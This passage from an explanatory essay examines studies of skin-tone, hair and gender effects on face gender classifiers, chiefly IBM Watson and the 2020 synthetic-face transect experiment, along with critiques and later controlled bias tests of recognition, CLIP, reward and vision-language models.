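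The realistic method gave a less clear result for the darker-skinned women, because lightening corrected the label for 9 of the 212. Muthukumar and colleagues count this as very few, but Watson had misclassified only about 35 of these women before lightening, so it removed roughly a quarter of the errors. Lightening may also have made some correct labels wrong, which the researchers don't report, so the net gain was at most about 4 of the 16 percentage points. They call the effect of skin type "minimal", which is a little strong, but skin tone clearly wasn't the main cause.

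They then looked at hair, because most of the darker-skinned women whom Watson misclassified had short hair. They sorted all the women by hair length and found these accuracies:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy with long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Hair length clearly matters for both groups. To see how much of the gap it explains, we can ask what would happen if the darker-skinned women had short hair only as often as the lighter-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues didn't do this calculation, but their table allows it:

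- darker-skinned women as they are: 0.72 × 75% + 0.28 × 92% = 79.8%
- lighter-skinned women as they are: 0.46 × 90% + 0.54 × 99.5% = 95.1%
- darker-skinned women with the lighter-skinned group's mix of hair lengths: 0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% = 84.2%

The change closes about 4 of the 15 points. Giving the lighter-skinned women the darker-skinned group's mix instead closes only 2.5 points. These numbers are approximate because the averages come out slightly below Watson's published accuracies. Most of the gap remains because Watson did worse on darker-skinned women at either hair length.

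This calculation concerns Watson, and the two ResNets in the 2020 experiment may have relied more on hair. The two-way split also ignores differences in hair length within each group. If the darker-skinned women in the "short" group tended to have much shorter hair than the lighter-skinned women, hair could explain more than 4 points.

Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the photographs so that no hair was visible and classified them with models that worked from the face alone. One model correctly labelled 66.3% of the darker-skinned women and 80.6% of the lighter-skinned women. A more modern one, which they ran with two settings, had gaps of 15 and 20 points. So a gap of about the same size can arise without any information about hair, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gap is mainly a side effect of hair length. This doesn't prove that hair was unimportant to Watson's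 results, since a classifier may use hair when it's visible. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the 2018 work but don't discuss the cropping test.

If neither skin tone nor hair length explains most of the gap, something else about the faces must. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, together with makeup. They searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough for a classifier to label it female, and these parts tended to show reddish lips, eyes and prominent cheekbones. This is suggestive at best, because it shows what helped the classifier recognize women but not why it misclassified some of them.

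The 2020 paper recommends adding short-haired women of all races to the training images, rather than just dark-skinned women. But if facial features that vary with ancestry cause many of the errors, adding more Black women is a good idea.

### Can a generator trained mostly on white faces reveal racial bias?

Liz O'Sullivan, technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, criticized the 2020 paper in an email to VentureBeat that July. Her main technical objection was that race is more than skin colour. She argued that a generator trained mostly on white faces will fail to reproduce other features that are more common on Black faces. If so, the results may not apply to real Black people.

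The researchers concede part of this. They noticed that StyleGAN2 tended to produce white-looking faces and attributed this to the photographs in FFHQ. They reply that human ratings allowed them to steer towards parts of the latent space that random sampling rarely reaches, which partly corrects the imbalance. They also argue that the generator doesn't have to be perfect if people rate every face in the test.

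Ratings solve the problem of wrong labels, but they can't make up for a kind of face that the generator never produces. Balakrishnan and his co-authors acknowledge that they couldn't determine which facial features and combinations StyleGAN2 could generate. The raters also judged skin colour rather than race or face shape, so the experiment can't show how many of the dark-skinned faces looked Black.

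The IBM results strengthen O'Sullivan's objection. A transect is supposed to give the light-skinned and dark-skinned versions of a face the same features. This is the right design for isolating skin tone, but it removes most of the other differences between, for example, Finnish and Senegalese women. If some of those differences cause the errors, a classifier could do equally well on light and dark faces in the transects and still fail much more often on real Black women.

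Later work on other kinds of systems gives more reason for caution about synthetic faces. Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, tested five detectors, programs that try to tell generated faces from photographs. They used faces from two generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, and controlled 25 attributes. White skin had a significant effect on four of the detectors. For two of those four, the effect appeared only on the StyleGAN faces, so a study that used only Stable Diffusion would have missed it.

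Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, compared generated and real faces using four image scorers, which rate the quality of pictures and help developers choose training images. Xu changed only the lightness of the skin in 54 generated images and 210 photographs. One scorer, LAION-Aesthetics, strongly favored darker skin on the generated faces. On the photographs it favored lighter skin, and the effect was 6.5 times smaller. Xu found that the results from generated faces didn't carry over reliably to photographs for any of the four scorers.

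A gender classifier does a different job from an image scorer, so this isn't evidence that the 2020 result is wrong, but a result on synthetic faces still needs checking on photographs. The recolouring test on Watson was such a check, and skin tone again had a small effect. The two experiments used different classifiers and kinds of images, and had different weaknesses. For example, earrings may have hidden an effect in the transects, but recolouring a photograph doesn't add earrings. The agreement between the two experiments is the best reason to believe that skin tone alone has little effect.

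O'Sullivan had moral objections too. She compared changing the race of a face to blackface, and she warned that if face recognition works better on dark faces, the authorities will use it disproportionately to surveil and imprison people with darker skin. The 2020 paper has no real answer to the second objection. The ethical advantages it lists for synthetic faces concern the privacy and rights of people whose photographs would otherwise be in the test. O'Sullivan's warning is about whether anyone should improve the technology, and it would apply even if the measurements were perfect.

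### What if the raters are biased?

The experiment counts a classifier's label as an error only if it differs from the raters' label, so it cannot detect a bias that the classifier shares with the raters.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a generator makes 100 dark-skinned and 100 light-skinned faces, all meant to look female. Raters see 10 of the dark-skinned faces and 2 of the light-skinned ones as male. The classifier labels those same faces male, along with 5 others in each group, for a total of 15 dark-skinned faces and 7 light-skinned ones. Yet the measured error rates for women, which count only the faces raters saw as female, are almost the same, at 5 out of 90 (5.6%) for dark-skinned faces and 5 out of 98 (5.1%) for light-skinned ones.

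Balakrishnan and his co-authors treat the average rating as an objective quantity because the raters largely agreed, but people who share a bias will agree too. It's also unclear what an unbiased answer would be for an artificial face. This matters in practice when people apply the results to real women, whom both observers and software can misjudge.

Some evidence suggests that people do make this kind of error. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, cite research in which American children aged four to eight were slower and less accurate at recognizing the gender of Black women. Adults rating pictures online may do better, but the 2020 paper doesn't report who the raters were or whether their answers depended on their own background.

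In their later study of face recognition, Liang and colleagues admit that they couldn't ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. They mention the well-known finding that people are better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group. They saw no sign of such a bias in the ratings, but they still recommend recruiting a more diverse group. (Hausladen and colleagues, who reused the faces, describe the same raters as diverse because the recruitment was worldwide, which is more than Liang and colleagues claim.)

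### Controlled tests of other systems

Perona co-wrote three later studies that applied similar controls to other systems. All three found bias, so controlling for confounders doesn't always make a gap disappear.

In *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021) started with 30,000 real photographs of celebrities and located each one in StyleGAN2's latent space. They then paired women with men whose photographs were nearby in that space and so looked similar in age, skin colour, pose and background. This gave them 1,000 photographs, two of each person.

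All three face recognition models they tested did worse on women. The gap was larger among the matched photographs than in the full collection, which suggests that other differences between the men and women had been hiding some of the bias. The matching couldn't balance makeup, because hardly any of the men wore it, so makeup may account for part of the remaining gap.

Liang and colleagues returned to synthetic faces. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces: white, Black and East Asian, each male and female. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression. This produced 48,000 pairs of faces, and people gave 555,000 ratings of the faces and of whether each pair showed the same person. All three of the research face recognition models tested were most accurate on white faces. One did especially badly on Black women, and all three did worst on Black men when the faces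 in a pair differed in age.

A possible objection is that the generator may produce less varied Black faces, so that different people look more alike. But human raters found pairs about equally similar across demographic groups, which counts against this. The researchers also repeated the test with the hair removed and got similar results.

Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well a text fits an image, on the same set of faces. They compared each face with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", and with neutral phrases as a baseline. CLIP associated Black women with competence less than any other group when they frowned, and more than any other group when they smiled broadly. The association also weakened as they got older. This decline with age was much less clear in two collections of real photographs, where expression, lighting and pose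 varied freely. The controlled test therefore uncovered a bias that the uncontrolled photographs had obscured, whereas in the 2020 paper it had removed an apparent bias.

None of this contradicts the finding that skin tone alone has little effect on gender classifiers. Singh and his co-authors studied the effect of gender, which was also large in the 2020 experiment. The other two studies varied race as a whole. The latent direction for race came from a classifier's labels, so moving along it changes face shape and other features as well as skin tone. The results can't show which of these mattered.

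The tasks also differ. A face recognition model has to tell two Black women apart, whereas a gender classifier only has to put both on the same side of a threshold. A model could fail at recognition and still classify gender correctly. For the same reason, these studies can't confirm the 2020 result either.

Hausladen and colleagues overstate the 2020 paper's findings when they cite it for the claim that bias in the test sets better explains the errors of commercial classifiers on darker-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran only their own two classifiers on the synthetic faces.

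### Tests from 2026

Researchers have since used controlled faces to test newer kinds of models, again mostly varying race as a whole. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Liang's faces and two other matched sets to test reward models, which score generated images and help developers tune image generators. Two of these models, HPS and ImageReward, generally gave the highest scores to images of white people. Xu reports that Abdel Magid and her co-authors considered using skin tone instead of race but rejected it. One of their reasons, which is close to O'Sullivan's objection, was that skin tone leaves out features such as hair texture.

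Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, avoided fully synthetic images. They used an AI image editor to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, changing the race and gender of the face while keeping the clothes, pose and background. They showed pairs of these versions to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person appeared to earn more. The models often chose white men and rarely chose Black women. When asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, they tended to choose women. These biases concern what a model infers about someone's life, and they could exist in a model that identifies everyone's gender correctly.

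In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) carried out a test closer to the 2020 experiment. They ran three openly available gender classifiers on 26,400 faces generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion. Each prompt named a race and a gender, and most added a description such as "intelligent" or "untrustworthy". The classifiers made more errors on women than on men, especially on women whom the prompt described negatively. This agrees with the 2020 finding on gender.

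The experiment has much looser controls, though, because changing one word in a prompt can change the whole face. Doh and colleagues also took the gender in the prompt as the correct answer, so if Stable Diffusion drew a woman who looked like a man, a classifier that labeled the face male was marked wrong. Balakrishnan and his co-authors avoided this problem by using human ratings. None of these later studies ran a commercial gender classifier on controlled faces, as Muthukumar and colleagues had done with Watson.
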